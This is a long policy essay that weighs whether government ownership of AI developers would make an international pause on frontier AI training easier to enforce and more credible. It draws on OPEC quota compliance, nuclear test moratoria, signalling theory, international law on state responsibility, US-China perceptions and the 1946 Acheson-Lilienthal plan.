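The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas for its members since 1982. Most members own all or nearly all of their main oil company, so they should find a limit easy to enforce. They should also want one, because lower output raises prices for all of them. In 2014, the political scientist Jeff Colgan examined how well they had kept to their quotas.

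Between 1982 and 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time. Its nine main members produced an average of 10% more than they had agreed to, or about 1.8 million barrels a day. All but two members overproduced more than 80% of the time. Changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in production. When members stayed within their quotas, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

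Colgan also compared 42 oil-producing countries and found that OPEC members pump a smaller share of their reserves each year than non-members, but the difference isn't statistically significant after accounting for factors such as investment risk and reserves per person. He concluded that there's no good evidence that OPEC acts as a cartel. Another of his tests found that joining OPEC doesn't slow a country's output. Michael Levi, an energy specialist, objected in the Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC Paper Tiger New Study Says Yes* that countries with fast-growing production may be the most likely to join, so their output might have grown even faster outside OPEC. In a reply that Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan accepts that quotas may also anticipate some cheating, which makes the 96% figure less damning.

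An example shows why owners cheat on a limit that benefits them all. Suppose that oil costs $80 a barrel and a member producing 3 million barrels a day secretly adds 100,000. If the extra oil lowers the world price by 1%, or $0.80, the cheater's revenue changes by

(0.1 million × $79.20) − (3 million × $0.80) ≈ +$5.5 million a day.

If the other members together produce 27 million barrels, they lose

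27 million × $0.80 = $21.6 million a day.

Every member faces this temptation, and state ownership doesn't reduce it, because the government collects the extra revenue. OPEC also can't fine members. In terms of the earlier model, most OPEC breaches are deliberate decisions by owners.

Some breaches of oil production targets are involuntary. In 2025 Kazakhstan, which belongs to the wider OPEC+ group, exceeded its target for months as an American-led consortium expanded the Tengiz field. Its energy minister said the government couldn't make the foreign companies that run its largest fields cut back. The government also wanted the revenue, so this was a convenient excuse, but full state ownership would have removed the excuse.

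### The cut of April 2020

Governments reached the largest oil output deal in history in about a month. In March 2020 Russia refused to cut production as the pandemic reduced demand, and Saudi Arabia responded by ordering its state-controlled company, Aramco, to pump as much as it could. Prices collapsed, and on April 12 the OPEC+ countries agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, almost a tenth of world supply, starting on May 1. Governments used very different methods to carry out the cut.

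| Producer | Who could order a cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | The energy ministry, through state-controlled Aramco | Output fell from about 12 million barrels a day in April to about 7.5 million in June |
| Russia | The government, over state-controlled and private companies | Output fell close to the target of 8.5 million within a month |
| Iraq | The oil ministry, though foreign contractors ran the largest fields and the Kurdish region sold its own oil | It delivered less than half of its promised cut in May |
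| Norway | The petroleum ministry, through production permits | It cut 250,000 barrels a day in June and 134,000 for the rest of the year |
| United States | No federal official, but Texas regulators could limit output in their state | Output fell from almost 13 million barrels a day in March to about 10 million in May, without an order |

The group as a whole reported 87% compliance in May. That means it delivered

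0.87 × 9.7 million ≈ 8.4 million barrels a day

of the promised cut. In June compliance rose to 107%, helped by extra voluntary cuts from Saudi Arabia and its Gulf neighbours. OPEC+ then told countries that had fallen short to make up the difference with deeper cuts over the following months.

These percentages measure how much of the promised cut a country made, while Colgan's compare its total output with its quota. A country that promises to go from 11 million barrels a day to 8.5 million, and exceeds its new quota by 10%, produces 9.35 million. Its compliance is (11 − 9.35) ÷ 2.5 = 66%. By that measure, 87% was far better than OPEC's usual record. The Cato Institute (2023) doubts OPEC's power partly because geological and technical obstacles make it hard to change output quickly, but Saudi Arabia cut its production by more than a third in two months during an emergency.

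Aramco's obedience also supports North and Weingast's worry about rulers with too much discretion. The same ministry ordered the company to flood the market and, within a few weeks, to make its deepest cut in decades, so customers and rivals had no reason to treat either order as permanent.

Igor Sechin, who runs the state-controlled oil company Rosneft, was the best-known Russian critic of cutting output alongside OPEC, while Lukoil, a private company, generally supported it. In May 2020 both companies cut output because the government told them to. Norway could also limit output without changing who owned its oil companies, because its permits covered both private and state-owned ones.

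The United States presented the fall in its output as its contribution, although low prices had caused the fall. Two private producers, Pioneer and Parsley, asked the Texas Railroad Commission to limit output across the state. The commission had set such limits for decades until the early 1970s, and OPEC's founders had modelled their organisation on it. Larger companies and trade groups objected, and on May 5 the commissioners rejected the request by two votes to one. The commission had clear legal power to act, so its refusal suggests that Washington might not use new powers over AI even if some developers wanted it to.

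After the 2020 deal, Colgan's *OPEC at 60* (September 2020) still described an organisation that sets easy targets and often misses even those. Members' targets remain a poor guide to what they produce. Lee's *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels* (2026) reports that seven countries agreed on October 31, 2026 to keep December's output requirements at September's levels. EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026) reports that most of the Gulf members were then pumping less than their targets allowed because war involving Iran had disrupted their exports.

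### Where AI differs

There seems to be no known case of a state weapons laboratory setting off a nuclear explosion against its government's orders. This supports the claim that governments can halt programs they own. But governments owned the laboratories throughout, so ownership can't explain why one moratorium lasted 19 months and another more than 30 years. The end of the Cold War probably explains more of the difference, because after it neither Washington nor Moscow expected new warheads to be decisive. A pause on AI would begin in conditions more like those of 1958, with both sides expecting the next advance to matter a great deal.

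The stewardship programme suggests that state laboratories have an advantage, because a government can pay them to do something else. Their directors mainly want a budget, interesting work and a future for their staff, whereas private shareholders want growth, and replacing the lost value of a company like OpenAI would cost far more than $3.6 billion a year. Congress could offer a state AI laboratory a large safety research programme in place of work on new models. But the chance to build some of the fastest computers in the world helped persuade the weapons laboratories, and a government could hardly offer AI developers more chips in return for a pause.

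Nobody outside government buys nuclear tests, so stopping them took nothing from consumers. An oil cut is unpopular with drivers but can raise the producers' income. OPEC's members still broke their quotas, even though keeping them would have made the group richer. A halt to frontier training would disappoint customers who want better models and cost the owner money, so a government would have to resist pressure from both.

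AI also changes faster than warheads did. A bomb designed in 1958 was not obsolete in 1961. By the slowest estimate that Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over 34 months, the length of the first moratorium, that comes to

3^(34/12) ≈ 22.

A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the start would take about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the end, unless a ban on research into better algorithms slowed the decline.

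Breaches of an AI pause would also be harder to detect and to make up for. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear test, and traders estimate oil exports by counting tankers. A training run produces no comparable signal, so other governments would depend on inspections, informants and power records. Iraq could make up for the oil it overproduced in May by pumping less in the autumn. A government that secretly trained a dangerous model would still have it even if it cancelled its next run.

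## Do rivals believe a government that owns its developers?

Inspectors would miss some breaches of a pause, so each government would also have to judge whether the other meant to keep its word. State ownership could make a rival either more or less trusting. A government that shuts down its own project gives up something valuable and can't blame anyone else if the work continues. But a government that bought its developers may have done so because it wants powerful AI for its armed forces.

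No published study seems to measure how Chinese or American officials would weigh these points. The evidence consists of public statements, commentators' judgement and theories about older disputes.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Any government can promise to stop, so rivals look for signals that a dishonest government would be unwilling to send. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they ensure that breaking their word would have consequences for them, such as the anger of voters at home. They sink costs when they commit resources in advance, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover them whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies this distinction to international institutions, which can bind a government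 or let it show its intentions by giving something up.

Closing a frontier developer is mostly a sunk cost, and the model used earlier shows when it would convince a rival. In that model, a mutual halt is worth 4 to a sincere government and a mutual race is worth 2, so the government gains 2 if its rival believes it and halts too. Now take a government that earns so much income and prestige from AI (b in the model) that it intends to race whatever its rival does. It gets 3 + b if it tricks the rival into halting and 2 + b if it doesn't, so its gain from being believed is

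(3 + b) − (2 + b) = 1.

If closing the developer lowers a government's payoff by 1.5, only the sincere government will close it, not the deceiver, so the rival can trust a government that does.

This fails if the deceiver loses less by closing the developer. Suppose it secretly moves half of the project to a military site, so that it loses only 0.75 from the closure. It will then imitate the sincere government, because it gains 1 from being believed. Destroying chips in front of inspectors would be a better signal than cancelling a project, because nobody can use destroyed chips somewhere else. Racing alone may also be worth more than the model assumes. If it were worth 5 + b, the deceiver would gain 3 from being believed, which is more than the sincere government gains, and rivals could not tell them apart by any sacrifice made in advance.

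A penalty for cheating works differently because a sincere government never expects to incur it. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a penalty worth more than 2 outweighs a gain of 1. With the larger prize, the penalty has to be worth more than 6.

State ownership could strengthen both kinds of signal, because a sole owner bears the whole loss from a closure and has a harder time escaping blame for a breach. China did escape blame, however, after the ring magnet sale.

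In Fearon's theory, leaders tie their hands by making commitments that an audience at home would punish them for breaking. But voters who receive dividends from AI might instead punish a leader for keeping the pause. Foreign governments would then have to impose most of the penalty for breaking it, for example by restricting trade or resuming their own training.

### What a takeover would suggest

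Buying the developers would also be expensive, but it would reassure rivals less than closing them. In Fearon's definition, a sunk cost doesn't change how well a state would do in a fight. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that mobilising troops costs money but also makes victory more likely. In models with both effects, leaders can sometimes bluff successfully, which they can't do in models with only one.

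A government that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on AI developers and combines their chips and researchers is better prepared to race, even if it says it wants to stop. As with military mobilisation, a rival can't tell from the act alone what the government intends. Intelligence officers who remember Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons, would also wonder whether a civilian state AI laboratory was hiding other work.

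*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most detailed warning about how a rival might react. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They consider a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. In their scenario, the US government uses emergency powers to send AI chips to a desert compound full of leading researchers.

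In their view, China would have reason to stop such a project whether or not it succeeded. If the Americans lost control of a superintelligence, it could threaten everyone, and if they kept control, they could use it to dominate China. Satellites would easily spot the compound. China might begin by spying and then secretly tamper with training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, and finally strike the data centres with missiles. Moving the chips deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, and wouldn't protect them from hackers or disloyal staff.

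Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They expect that a superintelligence project of this kind would typically lead to extreme escalation.

They also doubt that a voluntary pause would work. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one, and without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. But they argue that a state can threaten sabotage to demand inspections, and that its rival has reason to accept them to protect its data centres. A crash project could therefore frighten both governments into a verified halt, or it could provoke an attack before they agreed on anything.

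This argument depends more on a project's aim than on its owner. Hendrycks and colleagues write that large corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects", and that a private attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten China as much as a government one. A government takeover matters because a rival might treat it as evidence that the project seeks such a monopoly. The argument is also a prediction, based on comparisons with nuclear deterrence and with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, rather than on cases of states sabotaging each other's AI projects.

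### When a company's breach counts as the state's

If a state-owned developer broke the cap, other governments would have to decide whether its owner had broken the agreement. The general rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. They hold a state responsible for an action or failure to act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

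Rajavuori's *Between States and Firms* describes how bailouts, sovereign wealth funds and expanding national champions have revived state ownership of companies since the early 2000s. But neither ownership nor general control is enough to make a state responsible for a company's conduct, as Bekker (2023) explains in *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the state is responsible only if the conduct meets at least one of several tests.

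| Test | What has to be true | Example under a pause agreement |
|---|---|---|
| State organ | The developer is legally part of the government | A government laboratory trains a banned model, even against orders |
| Governmental authority | The law gives a company public powers, and it commits the breach while using them | A state company with the legal power to inspect chips falsifies its count |
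| Instructions, direction or control | The government ordered or controlled the particular conduct | A minister tells a company to begin a secret training run |
| Adoption | The government later accepts the conduct as its own | After the run becomes public, the government defends it and keeps the model |

The control test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war, because nobody had proved that the United States controlled the operations in which those violations took place. The commission's commentary applies similar reasoning to companies. If a state-owned company seizes property, the seizure counts as the state's act only if there is evidence that the state used its ownership to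 bring it about.

If the managers of a state-owned AI company exceeded the training cap without telling the government, the training might not count as the state's act under the general rules, even if the government owned every share. The training would count if the same people worked in a government laboratory, because a state is responsible for its own organs even when they disobey. The excuse that China used for the ring magnets therefore has some basis in law, and a government could keep that excuse available by keeping its developer a separate company.

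The parties to a pause agreement could remove this excuse by accepting responsibility for their countries' AI training, whether government agencies or private companies carry it out. States are free to agree on special rules like this, and they did so for activities in space in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

An agreement could also require governments to prevent violations, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. A government would then breach the agreement by failing to stop a company, whoever owned it. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. It accepted indirect evidence of this knowledge because only Albania controlled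 the area. A government would have similar trouble denying that it knew about a large data centre on its own territory.

Nationalising the developers would add little to a government's legal responsibility under either clause. The International Law Commission's articles require the responsible state to end the breach and repair the damage, and they allow injured states to take countermeasures to make it do so. The law of treaties, which is separate, determines whether injured states can also suspend the pause itself. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might act before these legal questions were settled, and suspicion alone would be enough to prompt the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

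### How Washington and Beijing read each other

According to the Cairo Review, the greatest danger is that each country will mistake the other's soft nationalisation for militarisation. It says Chinese analysts took Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 as proof that Washington will overrule a company's principles once AI becomes strategically important. They drew the same lesson from reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, which was using the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

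Other events also make American developers look like part of the national security system. A former director of the agency joined OpenAI's board, and President Biden used a Korean War-era law on defence production to demand information from developers. When American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, Chinese officials may take this as government policy. The essay also expects Beijing to see the suspension of Fable 5 as further evidence that developers belong to that system, and not mainly as a dispute about safety.

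American analysts, in turn, often describe Chinese developers as nationalised in all but name. The Cairo Review considers both views incomplete. It says there is no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use American developers' models. These claims are one commentator's reading, not based on a survey of officials or a systematic count of Chinese articles.

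US officials have treated the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek as both serving the state, even though their funding differed. Zhipu had investors backed by local governments, while DeepSeek's money came from its founder's hedge fund. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, saying that it was helping to modernise China's armed forces. That April, the title of a House committee report called DeepSeek the Chinese Communist Party's "latest tool" for spying and stealing. In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was assisting China's military and intelligence services.

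American officials have sometimes relied on ownership more directly. In a trade dispute over Chinese steel pipes, tyres and other goods, the Commerce Department treated Chinese suppliers as "public bodies" because the state held most of their shares. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled in 2011 that majority ownership wasn't enough and that a public body has to hold or use governmental authority. The United States objected to the ruling for years. China had argued that its state-owned companies were separate from the government, and it might argue this again if one of them broke a pause.

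Beijing's public response to the calls for a slowdown also had little to do with who owned the companies. On September 14, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower frontier development, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would obstruct good AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

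The Chinese government had an obvious reason to be suspicious. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, while accepting that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the day before Guo spoke, Trump played down the calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump and Amodei disagreed about slowing down, but both wanted the United States to stay ahead. If the US government had owned Anthropic, China would probably have been at least as suspicious of the same proposal.

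China's position may not be permanent. In the discussion with Leicht, Singer thinks the reaction reflected geopolitics and could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Castillo and Chan report that China's minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. A spokesperson's answer at a press conference is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept in private talks.

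It is harder to say how Beijing sees the proposed American stakes. The Cairo Review takes Trump's interest in them as a sign that Washington is coming to treat the developers as strategic infrastructure. Chinese analysts who already believe this would probably see a 5% government stake as confirmation, even if the fund only paid dividends. But this is a guess based on how they reportedly interpreted earlier events, and Chinese officials could just as easily dismiss the plan as American domestic politics.

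### If each side already assumes state control

The earlier model put the risk of involuntary defection at 30% for private developers and 5% for state-owned ones. But a rival that believes private developers already take orders from their government would use the 5% figure for them too. With a 10% risk of deliberate breach, it would estimate the chance of compliance at

0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86,

which is well above the two-thirds threshold. Nationalisation could not reassure this rival any further about the government's control. But if it made the rival expect more deliberate breaches, that estimate could fall to 62%, as in the earlier table, which is too low for a deal.

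A more suspicious rival might expect those breaches from the start, and nationalisation would not change its mind. Ownership makes a promise more believable only to a rival that thinks the companies are beyond their government's control. If the Cairo Review is right about Chinese analysts, few of them think the US government is unable to control OpenAI or Anthropic.

Nationalising DeepSeek would likewise tell Washington nothing new about Beijing's power over it, but it might seem to reveal something about Beijing's plans. The Cairo Review expects China to take over a developer only in unusual circumstances, such as a crisis over Taiwan, a company that resists the state's guidance, or evidence that American developers have crossed a dangerous threshold. American officials would ask which of these had happened. Suppose that they put the chance of a secret Chinese military project at 20%, and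 think that a takeover is three times as likely if there is one. The odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability from 20% to

0.75 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 43%.

A takeover that Beijing announced together with a halt, and opened to inspectors, would look less threatening.

Governments can also be wrong about how much control their rivals have over developers. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are. This mistake might help two governments sign a pause agreement, since each would believe the other could make its developers comply. It would hurt them later if a private American company broke the cap against Washington's wishes and Beijing mistook the breach for government policy.

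State ownership would make such accidents rarer, so it could help an agreement survive even if it didn't help the two sides reach one. If an accident happened anyway, Washington could prosecute the developer and show Chinese officials the evidence, which would be more convincing if the developer were private than if the government owned it.

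## Which forms of ownership help and which hurt

The best form of ownership for a pause would give a government the power to stop training but no financial gain from letting it continue. Few existing holdings work this way, because governments usually buy shares to collect profits or keep factories open.

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that no separate law restricts training.

| Arrangement | Power to halt | Revenue interest | Openness to inspection | Likely reading by rivals |
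|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | None | Small at 5%, large at 50% | No change | Slightly suspicious |
| Voting minority | Weak | Same as a passive stake of equal size | Slightly better | Somewhat suspicious |
| Golden share limited to ordering a halt | Strong but narrow | None | No change unless the terms add access | Reassuring if the terms are public |
| Full ownership by one state | Strongest | Largest | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Alarming unless a halt comes with it |
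| Taxation without ownership | None | Small to large, depending on the tax | Little change | Neutral |
| Ownership by an international body | Strong but shared | Shared among members | Best | Reassuring to members, alarming to outsiders |

### Passive and minority stakes

In 2008 the US government bought shares in most of the country's large banks without taking control of them. The Treasury's preferred shares carried almost no votes, although it could elect two directors if a bank missed six quarterly dividends. The dividend was 5% for the first five years and 9% after that, which encouraged banks to buy the government out. To limit bankers' pay, the government used legislation and the terms of the rescue rather than shareholder votes.

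Such a stake would do little harm to a pause. A fixed dividend doesn't grow with the company, and the rising rate gives the holding a natural end. The fund proposed for AI equity would instead hold ordinary shares indefinitely, and their value depends on the models investors expect next. The Alaskan fund it copies also helps to finance the state budget, as Reuters notes. If Congress came to rely on the AI fund too, a halt would leave a gap in public spending as well as in household income.

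A 5% stake without voting rights gets the lowest rating for power and doesn't change access. Its effect could grow if other countries copied it. An analyst at the research firm Forrester expects other governments to demand similar stakes as a condition of market access, Reuters reported. If they did, a halt would cost many governments money, including some that might otherwise have pushed for one.

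Voting rights add little to a small government stake. The US government's 10% stake in Intel carries votes, but the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A government that could vote freely and had a board seat would hear about large training runs early and could object to them, though the other directors could overrule it. Its director would also owe a duty to the company and couldn't freely share the company's plans with foreign inspectors.

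The Sanders fund, with half the equity, would have far more influence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), companies would have to separate out their AI businesses, and the government would take shares only in those. That would make it easier to control AI development inside a company like Google. But LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* suggests that the government could also borrow against the shares. A halt would then reduce the value of the collateral for public debt, giving finance officials another reason to oppose it.

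### A golden share that can stop training

The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government power over the company, but according to the law firm Cravath, the government can't sell the share and gets no economic benefit from it. The share lets the president appoint one independent director and withhold consent from a list of decisions. Holland and Alper report that the company needs that consent to cut or delay $14 billion in promised investment, move production or jobs abroad, or close or idle plants before certain dates.

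These powers are the opposite of what a pause needs, because they let the president prevent the company from stopping. Trump (2025) wrote in a letter that the share was meant to keep the company's American plants operating. But the same legal form could support a pause if a developer's charter forbade any training run above a set size from starting or continuing without the shareholder's consent. Requiring consent in advance would be important because, if training could go ahead until officials objected, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in little more than a day.

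A share like this would give the government no new reason to keep training going. But it would bind only the developers that had issued one, so each new company would have to issue its own. The federal government got its share in U.S. Steel because Nippon Steel needed the president's approval to buy the company. It has no such leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would have to offer them something in return for a share or pass a law requiring one. If Congress were willing to pass that law, it could cap training directly instead.

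China would also want to know who could give consent. Trump or a person he names controls the U.S. Steel share while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments take over afterwards, according to AP's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. A president with the same power over training runs could secretly consent to one. The agreement behind the share isn't public either, according to the law firm Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. For a pause, the other side would need to see the terms, and lifting a halt should require a second consent, from Congress or an international body.

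### Taxing developers instead

A tax gives a government revenue but no shareholder votes, so it doesn't add to the government's power to halt AI development. Corporate tax already gives the US government a larger financial interest in developers than a 5% stake would. How much a new tax would add to that interest depends on what is taxed.

In June, Anthropic listed several options in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), including a higher capital gains tax; levies on AI use, measured by tokens (the units of text a model processes), computing power or revenue; and "digital dividends" funded by taxes on the digital sector. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei also suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

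A pause would affect revenue from taxes on AI use, capital gains and training differently. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep selling their existing models, so a levy on use would still bring in money. Revenue from capital gains would fall with share prices. A levy on training would lose the revenue from every banned run, though it would require companies to report their computing power to the tax office, and inspectors could use those records. A government that wants to stay free to agree to a pause should therefore prefer to tax use.

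Anthropic's support for taxation is more tentative than the summer's news reports implied. Anthropic lists the digital dividend only among ideas for a time of record unemployment, and writes that it isn't ready to advocate any of them. In the same document, it proposes personal investment accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies. The government wouldn't own those shares, but every account holder, most of them voters, would lose money if AI development were halted.

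### Separating the owner from the regulator

Full ownership needs the most safeguards, because the same government would run the developer, collect its income and decide whether it had to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a US government project, without recommending that the government start one. The project would set danger thresholds in advance, and both technical staff and senior leaders could call an emergency halt. Before each new stage, the staff would have to make a positive case that it was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could reject plans to train a new model.

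Such a board would partly address the worry that a state laboratory can resume training as easily as it stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement, work that a laboratory built only to win a race would probably neglect.

For smaller holdings, the usual safeguard, which Kalash recommends, is a fund independent of the regulators. A regulator whose budget doesn't depend on the fund has less reason to worry about share prices, and fund managers who want a rule changed have to argue for the change publicly.

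Separating the agency that owns a developer from the agency that regulates it does much less to restrain a president who directs both. Trump controls the U.S. Steel share and has asked a Commerce Department official to monitor the company. The same department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, and the three AI bills before Congress would put the new regulator there. The Sanders fund would have seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. But in March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only for misconduct or neglect.

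A president who wanted to end a pause could probably replace officials who resisted. Fixed terms and public votes would slow that down and alert other countries. A rule that only Congress can lift the pause would be stronger, as long as Congress wanted the pause to last. In China, the Communist Party leadership directs both the companies' state shareholders and their regulators, so putting ownership and regulation in separate agencies would do little to reassure Washington.

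### The 1946 plan for international ownership

After the Second World War, American officials considered taking control of atomic energy away from every national government. Early in 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The consultants agreed unanimously that inspection alone couldn't prevent an atomic arms race. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

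The argument began with the overlap between peaceful and military nuclear work. A reactor built to produce power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If countries promised not to make bombs but ran their own reactors, inspectors would have to judge what each country meant to do with its plutonium.

Barnard and colleagues thought such inspection impossible. A single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The inspectors would need to know as much as the plant's own engineers, because they couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Able scientists wouldn't want to spend their careers on police work. And as long as countries suspected one another, each would have a reason to start a secret programme before the others did.

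*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the dangerous plants itself and do its own research. Countries and companies could carry on with safer activities under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's purpose, because if a country opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a "red light", whatever the country said about its plans. The research would also attract good scientists and keep the authority up to date.

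The consultants saw little difference between public and private owners within one country. They warned about production both by governments and by private organisations under government control. By that reasoning, nationalising OpenAI would not address the main problem, because the laboratory would still belong to one of the rival countries.

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the red-light idea without international ownership. An undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s would break the agreement whatever its owner used it for. But Barnard and colleagues were hopeful partly because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. If atomic energy came from clay or iron, they wrote, the problem would be vastly harder. Advanced chips are similarly scarce today because few factories make them. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, that scarcity becomes less useful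 for controlling AI.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) describes how the plan changed before the talks began. Baruch added punishments for countries that broke the rules and wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. But private owners softened the plan's terms on mines. Mining executives lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and a mining engineer on the American delegation thought it unworkable. Baruch's team settled on the vaguer word "dominion", which left room for private mines under licence.

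The American plan, which Baruch presented on June 14, 1946, would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then set up controls.

The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because foreign managers would interfere in matters that belonged to each state. The Soviets later accepted periodic inspections of declared sites but not inspectors stationed there permanently. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time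 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

Both countries' nuclear weapons programmes belonged to their governments, so state ownership on both sides wasn't enough to produce an agreement. The Soviet Union had no private mine owners who could object to the plan, yet its government rejected it. Wu partly blames American negotiators, who relied on a technically sound plan and paid little attention to what the Soviets could accept. The order of steps would be just as hard to settle for AI, because the leading country wants working controls before it gives anything up, while the country behind wants the leader to stop first.

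### Proposals for a joint AI project

Most current proposals for an international AI project would start with the United States and its allies, and would build advanced AI instead of stopping it. The most specific, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without permission. That limit is a thousand times the cap Scher and colleagues propose.

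A monopoly could make a slowdown easier, since no competitor among the members could overtake the project. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The founders would also share kill switches for the data centres, which would let other governments halt a partner's training without its cooperation. Finke assumes they will have no way to do this. Forethought doubts that the US government would accept the kill switches, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its share.

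The voting rules would do little to reassure China. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow equity, and major decisions would need two thirds of them. The founders together would have

52% + 15% = 67%,

which is just enough. Suppose that China joined, bought the whole 23% and won the support of everyone with a share of the reserved 10%. It would still have only 33% of the votes and couldn't block a major decision that the founders agreed on. The list of major decisions covers the release of models but not the start of a training run, so Washington could order one alone, within a safety policy that two thirds of the votes had approved.

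Forethought acknowledges that the plan would help the United States entrench its dominance in AI. It calls the proposal a work in progress, and the author has since become more hesitant about it. In its note on world government, Forethought warns that countries left outside such a project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it. It therefore wants outsiders to receive large benefits and believable promises that the project won't threaten their independence.

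Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow to absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. In contrast, the 1946 plan, though flawed, invited the main rival from the start.

A project owned jointly by the United States and China would fit the consultants' reasoning much better. Neither country could fall behind the other by stopping it, and engineers from both would work in the same buildings every day, supervising each other more closely than any inspector could. Members would still lose income in a halt, but all of them would lose it. However, the project would have to overcome the objections about sovereignty that defeated the Baruch Plan, and it would spread knowledge of how to build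 dangerous models to both countries. Finke considers a global project as a possible condition for relaxing a cap on training. That may be a better time for one than the start, since the two governments would by then have some practice in working together.

### Ownership on one side or both

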